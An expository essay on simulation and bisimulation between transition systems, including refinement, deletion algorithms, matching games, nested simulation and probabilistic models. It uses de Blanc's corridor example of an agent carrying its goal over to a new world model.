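# Simulation preorders and the asymmetry of refinement between models

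## An old goal in a new model: transition systems and simulation

In theoretical computer science, a simulation is a relation between two models of how something behaves. One model simulates another if it can match every step the other takes, and can keep matching from the states those steps lead to. The relation need not hold in both directions, because a loose model can match every step of a precise one and also allow steps that the precise one cannot match. Engineers mostly use simulations to check a large system through a smaller model. The relation also bears on what happens to an agent's goal when the agent changes its model of the world.

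Suppose a programmer gives an agent a model of its surroundings and defines a goal on the model's states, for example by counting some states as success or by giving every state a number (its utility) that the agent tries to make large. Later the agent adopts a better model, which has different states. Until someone defines the goal on the new states, the agent can't rank its plans. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis ("ontology" is his word for a model). His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a given temperature. In classical physics, temperature reduces to the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not refer to atoms at all, and then the agent can't score states the old way.

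The obvious way to carry over the old goal is with a function f that sends each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If U is the old utility function, then U(f(s)) is a utility for every new state s. But the choice of f needs justification. Also, f deals with states one at a time, whereas many goals are about what happens over time, such as eventually reaching the door or never entering the kitchen. For those goals, the steps of the two models have to correspond too. Simulation is a precise way of stating this correspondence in one direction.

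Researchers are still working out when concepts carry over between models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's variable is. If each agent's variable accounts for all the dependence between two parts of the observations, this is guaranteed exactly when each part alone is enough to determine the first agent's variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies because distant chunks of the gas share it, and their detailed states are independent given the temperature. The theorem applies only when the agents' predictions agree, but an agent often drops a model because it predicted wrongly or too vaguely. Simulation can compare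 models that disagree about what may happen, provided one of them allows everything the other allows.

### Transition systems and the corridor

A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. In *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*, Larsen, Schilling and Srba define it as a triple (S, Λ, T), where S is the set of states, Λ is the set of labels, and T is a set of triples (s, a, t), each standing for one step from s to t under the label a. The label on a step is an action label, such as "right" for a move to the right. A state label is what an observer can read off while the system is in that state, such as "left end". Authors often keep only one of the two kinds. Randour notes in *Modeling systems* that a "Kripke structure" is roughly a transition system without action labels, and a "labelled transition system" is roughly one without state labels.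 A model of an agent that both moves and senses needs both kinds of label.

The corridor in de Blanc's paper is small enough to check by hand. An agent can move left or right, and a move against an end wall changes nothing. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its sensor reads left end, middle or right end, and these three readings serve as the state labels. The model C4 has four cells, and C5 has five. We can add a coarser model, C3, with a single state for each reading.

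| Model | States | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | cells 1 to 4 | to the next cell up; from 4 to 4 | to the next cell down; from 1 to 1 |
| C5 | cells 1 to 5 | to the next cell up; from 5 to 5 | to the next cell down; from 1 to 1 |
| C3 | left end, middle, right end | left end to middle; middle to middle or right end; right end to right end | right end to middle; middle to middle or left end; left end to left end |

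C4 and C5 are deterministic because the current state and the action determine the next state. C3 is nondeterministic because each move from the middle, left or right, has two possible successors. Van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time* leaves open how such a choice is made and whether it has probabilities attached. Randour mentions two common uses of nondeterminism: to abstract from detail and to represent an environment that nobody controls. In C3 it comes from abstraction, since one state stands for all the inner cells and so omits the agent's distance from the wall.

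A trace is the record of one possible course of events. Larsen and colleagues define it as the sequence of action labels along a path; when states also have labels, such as the readings here, the trace includes those too. After a start at the left end and three moves right, the readings are left end, middle, middle, right end in C4, and left end, middle, middle, middle in C5. C3 allows both sequences and a third, left end, middle, right end, right end, which neither of the longer corridors can produce. In this sense, a model with more traces has more behaviour, even if it has fewer states.

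The goal of standing at the right end is easy to carry over, since all three models have exactly one state with that reading. A goal of standing in cell 3 of C4 would be harder. In C5, cell 3 is just as far from the left wall and cell 4 is just as far from the right wall, and the sensor gives the same reading in both. C3 has only one state for the whole middle.

### Simulation in one direction and in both

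Let M and N be transition systems. A relation R between the states of M and the states of N is a simulation if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

1. s and t have the same state label.
2. For every step in M from s to some s′ under an action a, N has a step from t to some t′ under the same action a, and the pair (s′, t′) is again in R.

The last clause of condition 2 requires the states that the two steps reach to meet the same conditions, so the matching continues at every later step. M ≼ N, read "N simulates M", means that some simulation pairs each initial state of M with an initial state of N. In the corridor, every state is an initial state because the agent might begin anywhere.

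If N simulates M, N has at least as much behaviour as M. N can match each step of any trace of M, so every trace of M is also a trace of N. But N can have all the traces of M and still not simulate it, because condition 2 also compares the options that remain open after each step.

C3 simulates C5. The relation R that shows this consists of all pairs (s, f(s)), where the map f sends cell 1 to "left end", cells 2, 3 and 4 to "middle", and cell 5 to "right end". From cell 3, whose partner is "middle", a move right takes the agent to cell 4. C3 has a matching step right from "middle" to "middle", and f(4) is "middle", so the new pair is in R. A second move right takes the agent to cell 5. C3's matching step is its other step right from "middle", which leads to "right end", and f(5) is "right end", so this pair is also in R. The other moves can be matched in the same way, so C5 ≼ C3.

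This follows from how C3 is constructed from C5. Katoen's *Bisimulation Quotienting* describes the general construction. An abstraction function f may merge states only if they have the same label, and the abstract model has a step from f(s) to f(s′) whenever the concrete model has a step from s to s′. Every concrete step therefore has a matching abstract step, so the pairs (s, f(s)) form a simulation. With the sensor reading as f, the construction gives the same C3 for any corridor of four or more cells, so C4 ≼ C3 also holds.

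C5 does not simulate C3. A partner for "middle" would need two possible steps right, one to a state that reads "middle" and one to a state that reads "right end", but each cell of C5 has only one successor under that action. Arguing case by case is tedious for larger models, but if they are finite, an algorithm can decide whether one simulates the other.

The relation ≼ is a preorder because every model simulates itself, and if N simulates M and P simulates N, then P simulates M. Van Glabbeek proves the second part by composing the two simulations, pairing x with z whenever the first simulation pairs x with some y and the second pairs that y with z. If an agent changes its model many times and each change respects ≼ in the same direction, then so does the whole series.

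Definitions differ a little on state labels. Pulte, in *Relating temporal models*, lets the simulating model have a smaller vocabulary, so that labels need to agree only on the terms it contains. In his example, a model with two states, "even" and "odd", simulates a model of the natural numbers in which each state's label gives both the number and its parity. This is useful when a new model describes things the old one had no terms for. Some textbooks relax the condition in another way, requiring only that whatever is true in s is also true in t. Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2012), in *Refinement Modal Logic*, prefer to preserve falsity as well, and condition 1 follows them.

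If M ≼ N and N ≼ M, the two models simulate each other, and their states are called similar. For example, if we split the right end of C4 into two states with the same reading and make a move right against the wall alternate between them, the altered corridor and C4 match each other's steps exactly. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, observed that mutual simulation is an equivalence relation and took the resulting classes of programs as approximations to the algorithms the programs express.

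A bisimulation is stricter because it is a single relation that meets condition 2 in both directions, so from every pair in it, N can match the steps of M and M can match the steps of N. For example, suppose one model is a counter that runs 0, 1, 2 and so on, with labels that give only the parity, and the other has two states, "even" and "odd", and alternates between them. Pairing each number with its parity gives a bisimulation, since each model can match every step of the other. Mutual simulation is weaker because it allows a different relation in each direction, so two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar.

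Larsen and colleagues explain the difference between simulation and bisimulation with a game. One player moves a token along a step of M, and the other must answer with a step of N that has the same label. N simulates M if the second player can always answer. In the bisimulation game, the first player may swap the two tokens before any round, and so can move in either model.

### Which model is the refinement

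In the literature on simulation, a refinement is the more definite of two models and has less behaviour, whereas in ordinary English, refining a description means adding to it. Bozzelli and colleagues quote the convention from work on data types that "C refines A if A simulates C". So in the plain case, M refines N when M ≼ N, and C5 refines C3. C5 has five states and C3 has three, but moving right three times from the left end has one possible outcome in C5 and three in C3.

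Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, arrive at the same convention from the logic of knowledge. They split bisimulation into three requirements. "Atoms" requires paired states to have the same label, "forth" requires the second model to match the steps of the first, and "back" requires the first to match the steps of the second. A simulation keeps atoms and forth, and a refinement keeps atoms and back. In their setting, steps lead to the situations that an agent considers possible, so a refinement, which has fewer of them, represents agents who have learned something. Even a model with all its steps removed refines the original, so a refined model is not necessarily a better one.

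A refinement need not be a part of the original model, so it can have more states. Bozzelli and colleagues give the example of a chain of four states joined by three steps. Copying the chain so that two arms of three steps each leave the same starting point gives a seven-state model that is bisimilar to it. Removing the last state of one arm leaves a six-state refinement of the original chain, which deletions from the chain itself could not produce. The researchers report that every refinement can be obtained by deleting parts of some bisimilar copy of the original.

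The terminology varies across the literature. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues admit that "refinement" can mean either the relation or the refined model, which is sometimes confusing. "Simulates" has also changed direction. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the term to handwritten memos by Milner from 1970 and 1971, in which a "real" program that stores its data in an awkward but efficient form simulates an unwritten "ideal" program that works on lists. In the convention behind M ≼ N, the more abstract model instead simulates the more detailed one, so with an unfamiliar paper it is safer to check which side has to match the steps than to rely on the verb.

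A new model need not refine the old one. An agent that moves from C3 to C5 when it discovers the five cells has refined its model, so the new model goes on the left of ≼ and the old one on the right. If an agent is short of memory and drops from C5 to C3, its old model refines its new one. An agent that moves from C4 to C5 when it learns of a fifth cell has gained a state but has not refined its model, because after three moves right from the left end C5 gives the reading "middle", and C4 has no matching trace.

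## Checking whether one model simulates another

To show that C3 simulates C5, we only had to write down a relation and check its pairs. Showing that no simulation exists is harder. There are more than a million relations between the four states of C4 and the five of C5, and checking them one by one would be impractical for larger models. For finite models, a simple procedure determines whether a simulation exists. It starts with every pair of states that could belong to a simulation and deletes the pairs that fail the check.

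### Deleting pairs until nothing changes

Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. To find out whether N simulates M:

1. Let R be the set of all pairs (s, t) in which s is a state of M, t is a state of N, and the two have the same state label.
2. Delete every pair (s, t) that has an unmatched step. This is a step in M from s to some s′ for which N has no step from t, under the same action, to a t′ with (s′, t′) in R.
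3. If anything was deleted, repeat step 2 with the smaller R. Otherwise stop.

N simulates M if the final R pairs each initial state of M with at least one initial state of N.

The procedure must repeat the check because a pair may pass only by relying on another pair that is later deleted. It must stop, since R has finitely many pairs and can only shrink. The pseudocode deletes one pair at a time, whereas the version above deletes all the failing pairs of a round together. Both give the same final R, and the round in which a pair is deleted is informative.

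The final R is a simulation because all its pairs have equal labels and none has an unmatched step. It is also the largest simulation, since the procedure never deletes a pair that belongs to any simulation. Let S be a simulation. Its pairs have equal labels, so they are all in R at the start. Suppose the procedure deletes some of them, and let (s, t) be among the first deleted. Then M has a step from s to some s′ that N could not match within R. But S is a simulation, so N has a step from t to some t′ with (s′, t′) in S. That pair was still in R, so the step had a match, which is a contradiction. Cécé, in *Foundation for a Series of Efficient Simulation Algorithms*, uses the same fact to justify much faster versions, in which each round also keeps every simulation that the previous relation contained.

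If an initial state of M has no partner in the largest simulation, it has none in any other, so a negative answer is conclusive.

### Three runs on the corridor

For C4 against C5, (2, 3) denotes cell 2 of C4 paired with cell 3 of C5. Eight pairs have equal labels: the two left ends, the two right ends, and the six pairings of C4's two inner cells with C5's three. The table shows when each pair is removed and a move that causes its removal.

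| Pair | Round | Unmatched move |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1 | left, to the left end in C4 but a middle cell in C5 |
| (2, 4) | 1 | right, to a middle cell in C4 but the right end in C5 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | right, to the right end in C4 but a middle cell in C5 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | right, to the right end in C4 but a middle cell in C5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | right, to (3, 3), which went in round 1 |
| (3, 4) | 2 | left, to (2, 3), which went in round 1 |
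| (1, 1) | 3 | right, to (2, 2), which went in round 2 |
| (4, 5) | 3 | left, to (3, 4), which went in round 2 |

The number of pairs falls from eight to four, then two, then zero, so C5 does not simulate C4. Both corridors are deterministic and allow both moves in every cell, so swapping them gives the same run with each pair reversed. Therefore C4 does not simulate C5 either.

Checking C5 against C3 starts with the five pairs (s, f(s)) from before. The first round finds no unmatched step, so the procedure stops with all five pairs remaining, which confirms that C3 simulates C5.

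To check C3 against C5, we start with the same five pairs reversed, but now C5 has to match the steps of C3. As we saw, no cell of C5 can match both of the rightward steps from "middle", so the first round removes all three pairs containing "middle". The pair of left ends and the pair of right ends remain, since a move away from the wall leads to a middle state in both models. The second round removes these two as well, because they depended on pairs that are no longer there, and no pairs are left.

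Checking whether one finite model simulates another takes polynomial time. *Computing simulations on finite and infinite graphs* (Henzinger, Henzinger and Kopke, 1995) gives an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of states times the number of steps. Trace inclusion requires only that every trace of M is also a trace of N, but checking it is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

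### The check as a game

The matching game from the previous section, started from a pair (s, t), is another form of the same test. Kučera and Mayr, in *Why is Simulation Harder Than Bisimulation?*, call the player who moves in M the attacker and the player who answers in N the defender. A player who can't move loses, and the defender wins any game that goes on forever. For models with state labels, we add the rule that the defender loses as soon as the labels under the two tokens differ.

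The final R gives the defender a winning strategy. From any pair in R, every attack has an answer that leads to another pair in R, so the defender never runs out of answers. The deleted pairs give the attacker a winning strategy. From a pair deleted in round k, the attacker has a step to which every answer leads either to unequal labels or to a pair deleted in an earlier round. By always choosing such a step, the attacker wins in at most k moves. The attacker can't win sooner against good play, because the pair survived k − 1 rounds and the defender can hold out for that many moves.

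In the bisimulation game, the attacker can change sides before any round, and this is enough to separate C5 from C3. With both tokens on the left end, the attacker moves right in C5, to cell 2, and the defender answers with "middle". The attacker then changes sides and moves right in C3, from "middle" to "right end". The defender can only go from cell 2 to cell 3, and loses. Had the attacker stayed in C5, the defender would have won.

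For finite models, the best algorithms for bisimulation are faster than those for simulation, even though bisimulation is the richer game. Kučera and Mayr explain part of the difference by turning a bisimulation game into a simulation game on two enlarged models, with at most two rounds for each round of the original. For the many kinds of model that allow this construction, any method for deciding simulation can also decide bisimulation with modest extra computation. Groote and Martens (2024), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation*, show that the gap is probably permanent. If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability, is true, no algorithm for simulation can run substantially faster than quadratic time.

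### Reading off the reason for a failure

When the check fails, the record of deletions shows why. In the table for C4 and C5, (1, 1) was deleted in round 3 because a move right leads to (2, 2), which had already been deleted because a move right leads to (3, 3). That pair had been deleted because another move right reaches the right end in C4 but a middle cell in C5. So the shortest sequence of moves from the left ends that C5 can't match is three moves right, and from the right ends it is three moves left.

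This is useful to someone replacing C4 with C5. The plan "move right three times" takes the agent from the left end to its goal in C4 but leaves it one cell short in C5. A failed check thus identifies a concrete case where the models' predictions differ, which an agent could test in a real corridor.

Martens and Groote (2023), in *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable*, count rounds the same way for bisimulation. If round k is the first to separate two states, then some observation k steps deep distinguishes them, and no shallower one does. They write such observations as logical formulas. An alternative is the attacker's strategy, which *Games for Bisimulations and Abstraction* (2016) recommends as the more detailed explanation because it leads to the particular states that cause the difference.

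A single sequence of moves is not always enough to show that one model fails to simulate another. Suppose the agent can only move right and does not know whether the corridor has four cells or five. In model N, the first move from the left end settles the length. In model M, the length stays open until the third move, which leads either to the right end or to one more middle cell. M and N have the same traces, yet N does not simulate M. The defender has to commit to a length on the first move, and the attacker can then pick the other length on the third. Because the attacker's third move depends on the defender's first, no fixed sequence of readings reveals the failure.

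In general, explaining why simulation fails takes a tree, with a branch for each answer the defender might give. *DeepSec* (2022), which describes a tool for checking security protocols, similarly notes that one trace is enough to refute trace equivalence, but refuting bisimilarity takes a winning strategy. For models with probabilities, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) proved that counterexamples to simulation have to be trees. Even when a single trace separates two nondeterministic models, a short one can be hard to find. Martens and Groote show that deciding whether a short one exists is NP-complete.

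### Choices that decide the result in advance

The procedure is mechanical, but someone has to choose its inputs, and the choice can settle the answer before any computing starts.

The state labels matter most. In step 1, they determine which pairs R contains at the start. If we remove the sensor readings from the corridor models, R starts with all 20 pairs of cells from C4 and C5, and none is ever removed, because both moves are possible everywhere. Each corridor then simulates the other, and the result is useless to an agent that wants to stand at the right end. If the sensor only distinguishes the right end from everywhere else, R starts with 13 pairs and still ends up empty, but the pair of right ends now lasts until round 7. The attacker has to move left four times, with the wall blocking the token in C4 on the fourth move, and then move right three times.

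De Blanc treats an agent's possible actions and sensor readings as fixed properties of its body, which gives both models a common set of labels. That is a reasonable default, but a goal may depend on something the sensor does not report. Take the goal of standing in cell 3 of C4. With sensor readings as labels, C3 simulates C4, but both inner cells have "middle" as their partner, so the simulation does not distinguish cell 3 from the other inner cell. If we add a label that marks cell 3, the check fails, because no state of C3 has that label and so cell 3 has no partner. To get any further, someone must decide which states of the new model should have the label, which was the original problem. A simulation check can test a proposed translation of the goal's terms, but the proposal has to come from elsewhere.

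The initial states matter only if some pairs survive. In the full corridor, comparing C4 with C5 leaves none, so the answer is negative whatever the initial states are. If the agent can only move right, three pairs survive: (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). In each pair, both cells are equally far from the right wall. If the agent may start at the left end, the answer is still negative, because cell 1 of C4 has no partner. If it always starts in the middle, the answer is positive, because the definition requires only that each initial state have *some* partner among the initial states of N. But if we know that the agent starts in cell 2 of both models, we need the pair (2, 2), which did not survive.

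Finally, the plain definition requires steps to match one for one. Suppose a new model of the four-cell corridor adds a warm-up step before each move, during which the motor starts and the agent stays where it is. Neither this model nor C4 simulates the other, since C4 has no warm-up steps and the new model can't move without one. De Blanc lists models with time steps of different sizes among the problems his method leaves open.

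Weak simulation allows for this by treating some steps as internal. The simulating model may take any number of internal steps before and after the step it has to match, and it may match an internal step by staying put. Under this definition, C4 and the warm-up model simulate each other. The same procedure can check weak simulation. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) adds each such combination of steps to the model as a single step and then applies the ordinary definition. Stuttering simulation is a similar relation for models with only state labels. It lets several steps match one, provided that the intermediate states are still partners of the state the other model is leaving.

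Which steps count as internal is again a choice. *A verification algorithm for Declarative Concurrent Programming* fixes a set K of observable actions and notes that "all these definitions are relative to a choice of K". The choice can also hide a failure that matters to the goal. Suppose the warm-up can repeat without limit. C4 still weakly simulates the new model, because it can match each warm-up step by staying put. But an agent that always tries to move right, which is sure to reach the right end in C4, may warm up forever in the new model.

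## Why two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar

Two models can simulate each other and still differ in what may go wrong after a single action. Mutual simulation therefore doesn't make them equivalent, and a goal for one may not carry over unchanged to the other.

In the notation used here, the model ab does a, then b, then stops. A plus sign marks a choice, so a(b+c) does a and then has both b and c available. In ab + a(b+c), two steps labelled a leave the initial state. One leads to a state where only b is possible, and the other leads to a state where both b and c are possible. All states have the same state label, so only the actions matter. In the corridor, a stands for entering through a door, b for moving right, and c for going back out.

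### A failing motor and a locking door

Compare ab + a with ab. In ab, the agent enters and can then move right. In ab + a, the motor may fail on entry, and then the agent can do nothing more. Let ab have the states t0, t1 and t2, in order. Let ab + a have the states s0, s1 and s2 along the branch where the motor works, and s3 for the state after a failure. Each model simulates the other:

- ab simulates ab + a by the relation {(s0, t0), (s1, t1), (s2, t2), (s3, t1)}.
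- ab + a simulates ab by the relation {(t0, s0), (t1, s1), (t2, s2)}.

The pair (s3, t1) can belong to a simulation even though the agent is stuck in s3 and can move in t1. A simulation only requires t1 to match the steps of s3, and s3 has none.

The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩true is true of ab + a and false of ab. Here ⟨a⟩φ means "some step labelled a leads to a state where φ is true" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that the agent can do a and reach a state where b is impossible.

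One might blame the trouble on stopping and patch the definition, so that a stopped state may only have stopped states as partners. The patch rules out (s3, t1), but it does not help with ab + a(b+c) and a(b+c). In a(b+c), the agent enters and can then either move right or go back out. In the other model, the door may lock behind it, leaving only the move right. Let a(b+c) have the states v0, v1, then v2 after b and v3 after c. Let the other model have u0, then u1 and u2 along the branch with the locked door, and u3, u4 (after b) and u5 (after c) along the branch with the open one. The simulations are:

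- a(b+c) simulates ab + a(b+c) by {(u0, v0), (u1, v1), (u2, v2), (u3, v1), (u4, v2), (u5, v3)}.
- ab + a(b+c) simulates a(b+c) by {(v0, u0), (v1, u3), (v2, u4), (v3, u5)}.

No pair here relates a state with no transitions to a state that has some. Yet the formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩true holds for ab + a(b+c), because an a-transition leads to u1, which cannot do c, and fails for a(b+c).

The opposite of that formula is a reasonable goal. It says that c is always available after a, which in the corridor means that the agent can always leave once it has entered. The model a(b+c) meets this goal and ab + a(b+c) fails it. If a designer verifies the goal in a(b+c) and the agent later adopts ab + a(b+c), simulation checks between the two models will succeed in both directions, but the agent may still lock itself in. Records of finished runs would not reveal the problem either, since in both models every such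 run is a then b, or a then c. Someone would have to try the door after entering and find that it doesn't open.

Both examples follow the same general recipe. If Q simulates P, then aP + aQ and aQ simulate each other. aQ simulates aP + aQ because Q can match every move P makes, and aP + aQ simulates aQ because it can always choose its aQ branch. The two models are bisimilar only if P and Q are. In the motor example, P is a stopped model and Q is b, while in the door example, P is b and Q is b+c.

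The recipe also works with whole corridors. C3 simulates C5, so we can take C5 as P and C3 as Q, with the agent entering at the left end. In the model aC3, the agent enters a corridor of unspecified length. In aC5 + aC3, it may instead enter a corridor of exactly five cells. These models simulate each other, but they differ once the agent has entered and moved right once. In aC3, it always has a chance of reaching the right end on its next move. In aC5 + aC3, it may be in C5, where the right end is still three moves away.

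### Where the argument from both directions breaks

M and N can each match the other without being bisimilar, because the two matchings may come from different relations. In the motor example, the partner of s3 is t1, but the partner of t1 in the other direction is s1. Following the partners there and back takes us from a state where the agent is stuck to one where it can move.

Neither relation's reverse is a simulation, so neither relation is a bisimulation. Reversing the relation by which ab simulates ab + a gives the pair (t1, s3), but t1 can take a b step and s3 cannot. The other relation does not include s3, so its reverse cannot match the step from s0 to s3.

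By the Cantor–Bernstein theorem, two sets are in one-to-one correspondence if each maps one-to-one into the other. No analogous theorem holds for simulations, since two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar.

We can treat the two models, placed side by side, as one transition system and call two of its states similar if each simulates the other. Similarity is then the same relation as bisimilarity if and only if similarity is itself a simulation.

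Similarity, where two states simulate each other, equals bisimilarity exactly when similarity is itself a simulation. If the two relations are equal, similarity is a simulation because bisimilarity is. For the other direction, suppose similarity is a simulation, and let s and t be similar. Then t can match every step of s with a step under the same action to a similar state. Similarity is symmetric, so s can match every step of t in the same way. Similarity is therefore a bisimulation, and all similar states are bisimilar. Bisimilar states are always similar, because a bisimulation and its reverse are both simulations, so the two relations are equal.

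In the door example, u0 and v0 are similar. Only the step from v0 to v1 can match the step from u0 to u1. State v1 simulates u1, but u1 does not simulate v1, so the states reached after one action are not similar.

We can therefore run the deletion procedure in both directions, keep the pairs that survive both runs, and test whether every step from a kept pair, in either model, can be matched by a step in the other model that leads to a kept pair. If every step can be matched and the initial states form a kept pair, the models are bisimilar. The door models fail this test on the step from u0 to u1.

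The bisimulation game also shows that the two models aren't bisimilar. When testing mutual simulation, the attacker picks a side before play starts and stays there, but in the bisimulation game the attacker can change sides between moves. Starting from u0 and v0, the attacker plays a in ab + a(b+c) and moves to u1, where only b is possible. The defender has to answer with v1. The attacker then changes sides and plays c from v1, which the defender can't match from u1. If the attacker starts in a(b+c) instead, the defender answers with u3, and the attacker can't win from u3 and v1 on either side.

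### Nested simulation

The number of times the attacker needs to change sides measures how far two models are from being bisimilar. Limiting this number gives the nested simulations, a series of relations between simulation and bisimulation.

A 2-nested simulation is a simulation R whose reverse is contained in a possibly larger simulation. If (s, t) is in R, then t must match the steps of s within R, and s must also simulate t. A 2-nested simulation is therefore a simulation that relates only similar states. It may exist in only one direction. The relation by which ab + a simulates ab is 2-nested, since each of its three pairs consists of similar states. No 2-nested simulation exists in the other direction, because it would have to contain (s3, t1), and these states are not similar.

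*Beyond Language Equivalence on Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2009) describes the corresponding game, in which the attacker starts on the left-hand side and may change sides at most once. One change is enough for the attacker to win in the motor and door examples.

Van Glabbeek places 2-nested simulation between ready simulation and bisimulation. Ready simulation requires related states to have the same possible next actions. A 2-nested simulation relates only states that simulate each other, and these always have the same possible next actions because each must match the other's first step. Every 2-nested simulation is therefore a ready simulation. The converse is false, because a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) + abc are equivalent under ready simulation but not under 2-nested simulation.

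Groote and Vaandrager (1992), in *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence*, arrived at 2-nested simulation by asking what an observer can learn about a model by building it into larger systems and watching how those behave. They allowed any larger system defined by rules in a certain format, including rules that look ahead to what will be possible later. An observer who sees only which actions occur can tell two models apart exactly when they are not similar. An observer who also sees when a run has ended can tell them apart exactly when they are not 2-nested equivalent, provided that each state has finitely many successors under each action.

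On their own, the two door models have the same finished runs, but they differ when the way to the right is blocked, so that b can no longer happen. In a(b+c), the agent can still go back out after entering. In ab + a(b+c), it may enter and get stuck. A goal that never depends on whether the agent gets stuck might carry over from one model to the other, but few goals for an agent are like that.

Even 2-nested equivalence falls short of bisimilarity. The models bc + b and bc are similar, by the recipe above. Apply the recipe once more, and the results are abc + a(bc+b) and a(bc+b). These are 2-nested equivalent, and the attacker now needs two changes of side to win:

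1. In abc + a(bc+b), the attacker does a and reaches the state where only bc remains. The defender does a and reaches bc + b.
2. The attacker changes sides and does b from bc + b, choosing the branch that then stops. The defender does b from bc and reaches a state where c is still possible.
3. The attacker changes sides again and does c. The defender's token is in a stopped state.

In *The Complexity of Deciding Characteristic Formulae Modulo Nested Simulation (extended abstract)*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2025) define nested simulation level by level, starting with plain simulation at level 1. For t to simulate s at a level n above 1, t must match every step of s so that the resulting states are again related at level n, and s must simulate t at level n − 1. In the corresponding game, the attacker can change sides up to n − 1 times. Each level is strictly finer than the one before,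 and bisimilarity is finer than all of them.

Each level also allows one more layer of negation in the formulas that can separate two models. Level 1 formulas use "and", "or" and ⟨a⟩, and level n formulas may also negate any formula from level n − 1. The formulas for the motor and the door have one negation, so they belong to level 2. We need two negations to separate abc + a(bc+b) from a(bc+b). The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩¬⟨c⟩true separates them, and it means that after some a, every b leaves c possible.

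More negation makes goals harder to analyse, but only up to level 3. With at least two actions, deciding whether some model satisfies a formula takes polynomial time at level 1, is NP-complete at level 2, and is PSPACE-complete from level 3 upwards, as it is for the full logic that matches bisimilarity.

For finite models, the series always reaches bisimilarity. Going up a level either separates some previously equivalent states or leaves the equivalence unchanged. If the equivalence is unchanged, it is a symmetric simulation, which we saw is a bisimulation. Each change adds at least one class of equivalent states, so level k is always enough for two models with k states in total. For infinite models, Aceto and colleagues credit Groote and Vaandrager with the corresponding result that, under a mild finiteness condition, states equivalent at every level are bisimilar.

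### Deterministic models

The two counterexamples depend on a choice between steps with the same label. If neither model has such a choice, mutual simulation implies bisimilarity. Van Glabbeek credits Park with first observing that for deterministic systems, all the equivalences from trace equivalence to bisimilarity coincide.

If two models are deterministic and have one initial state each, they are bisimilar exactly when they simulate each other. Bisimilar states simulate each other, and states that simulate each other have the same traces, so it remains to show that states with the same traces are bisimilar. Let R contain every pair (s, t) with equal traces. The trace of length zero records only the state label, so s and t have the same label. Suppose s has a step under a to s′. Then s has a trace whose first action is a, and t has the same trace, so t also has a step under a, to a unique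 state t′. Adding the label of s and the action a to the front of any trace of s′ gives a trace of s, and therefore of t. Since t can only reach t′ under a, the part after a is a trace of t′. By the same argument in reverse, every trace of t′ is a trace of s′, so (s′, t′) is in R. Steps of t have matches for the same reason, so R is a bisimulation.

Mutual simulation guarantees bisimilarity only if both models are deterministic. In the two counterexamples, ab and a(b+c) are deterministic and only their counterparts are not, so replacing one nondeterministic model with a deterministic one is not enough. Each model must also have a single initial state. Suppose one model may start in either b or b+c, and another always starts in b+c. Every step is deterministic, but the models simulate each other without being bisimilar, as in the door example with the entry step removed.

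If every action is also possible in every state, as in C4 and C5, then simulation in one direction is enough for bisimilarity. Suppose (s, t) is in a simulation and t has a step to t′ under a. Since a is possible in s too, s has a step under a to some s′, which t can match only with its step to t′. So (s′, t′) is in the simulation, which therefore also works in reverse.

### Models with probabilities

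Mutual simulation also guarantees bisimilarity when every choice has a probability. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) compared simulation and bisimulation on these models, and *Decision Algorithms for Probabilistic Simulations* (Zhang, 2009) reports the result that strong simulation in both directions coincides with strong bisimilarity for Markov chains in discrete or continuous time. "Strong" means that steps match one for one, with no internal steps left out.

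*Flow Faster* (Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues, 2008) defines a discrete-time Markov chain as a finite set of labelled states, each of which either stops or has successors whose probabilities add up to 1. A state t can simulate a state s only if the probability of each successor of s can be divided among successors of t that simulate it, with no successor of t receiving more than its own probability. In continuous time, t must also be at least as fast as s, so two states that simulate each other have the same exit rate.

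The failing motor shows why probabilities matter. Suppose one chain goes from the left end to the middle and then to the right end with certainty. In another chain, the motor fails in the middle with probability 0.1, and the agent stays there for good. The reliable chain simulates the unreliable one, since its middle state can match both the working and the broken middle states. But the unreliable chain does not simulate the reliable one, because it would have to match a working middle state of probability 1 and its own has only 0.9. Without probabilities, we could add a bad branch and leave the good one unchanged, but here the bad branch reduces the probability of the good one.

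A short proof covers models with actions as well. *On Coinductive Equivalences for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs (Long Version)* (2013) defines simulation for models where each state has at most one distribution under each action. If t simulates s, then for every set X of states, the probability that s moves into X is at most the probability that t moves into the states that simulate members of X. A set is closed if it contains every state that simulates one of its members. If s and t simulate each other, they therefore move into each closed set with equal probability.

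Let E be a class of states that all simulate each other, and let U be the set of all states that simulate members of E. U is closed, and so is the part of U outside E, because a state in E cannot simulate a state strictly above it. The probability of moving into E is the probability of moving into U minus the probability of moving into the part of U outside E. Both of these are the same from s as from t, so the probability of moving into E is too. RWTH Aachen's *Probabilistic simulation* requires a bisimulation to have equal probabilities for every such class, so states that simulate each other are bisimilar. This subtraction has no equivalent in models that specify only which transitions are possible.

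The result no longer holds if a state can have several distributions under one action and nothing determines which one applies. Zhang points out that ordinary transition systems are a special case of these mixed models, so all the counterexamples apply again. If an agent that uses C3 can assign a probability to each outcome of a move from the middle of the corridor, mutual simulation with another model that has such probabilities, from a fixed starting state, guarantees bisimilarity. There is no such guarantee if the agent knows only that both outcomes are possible.

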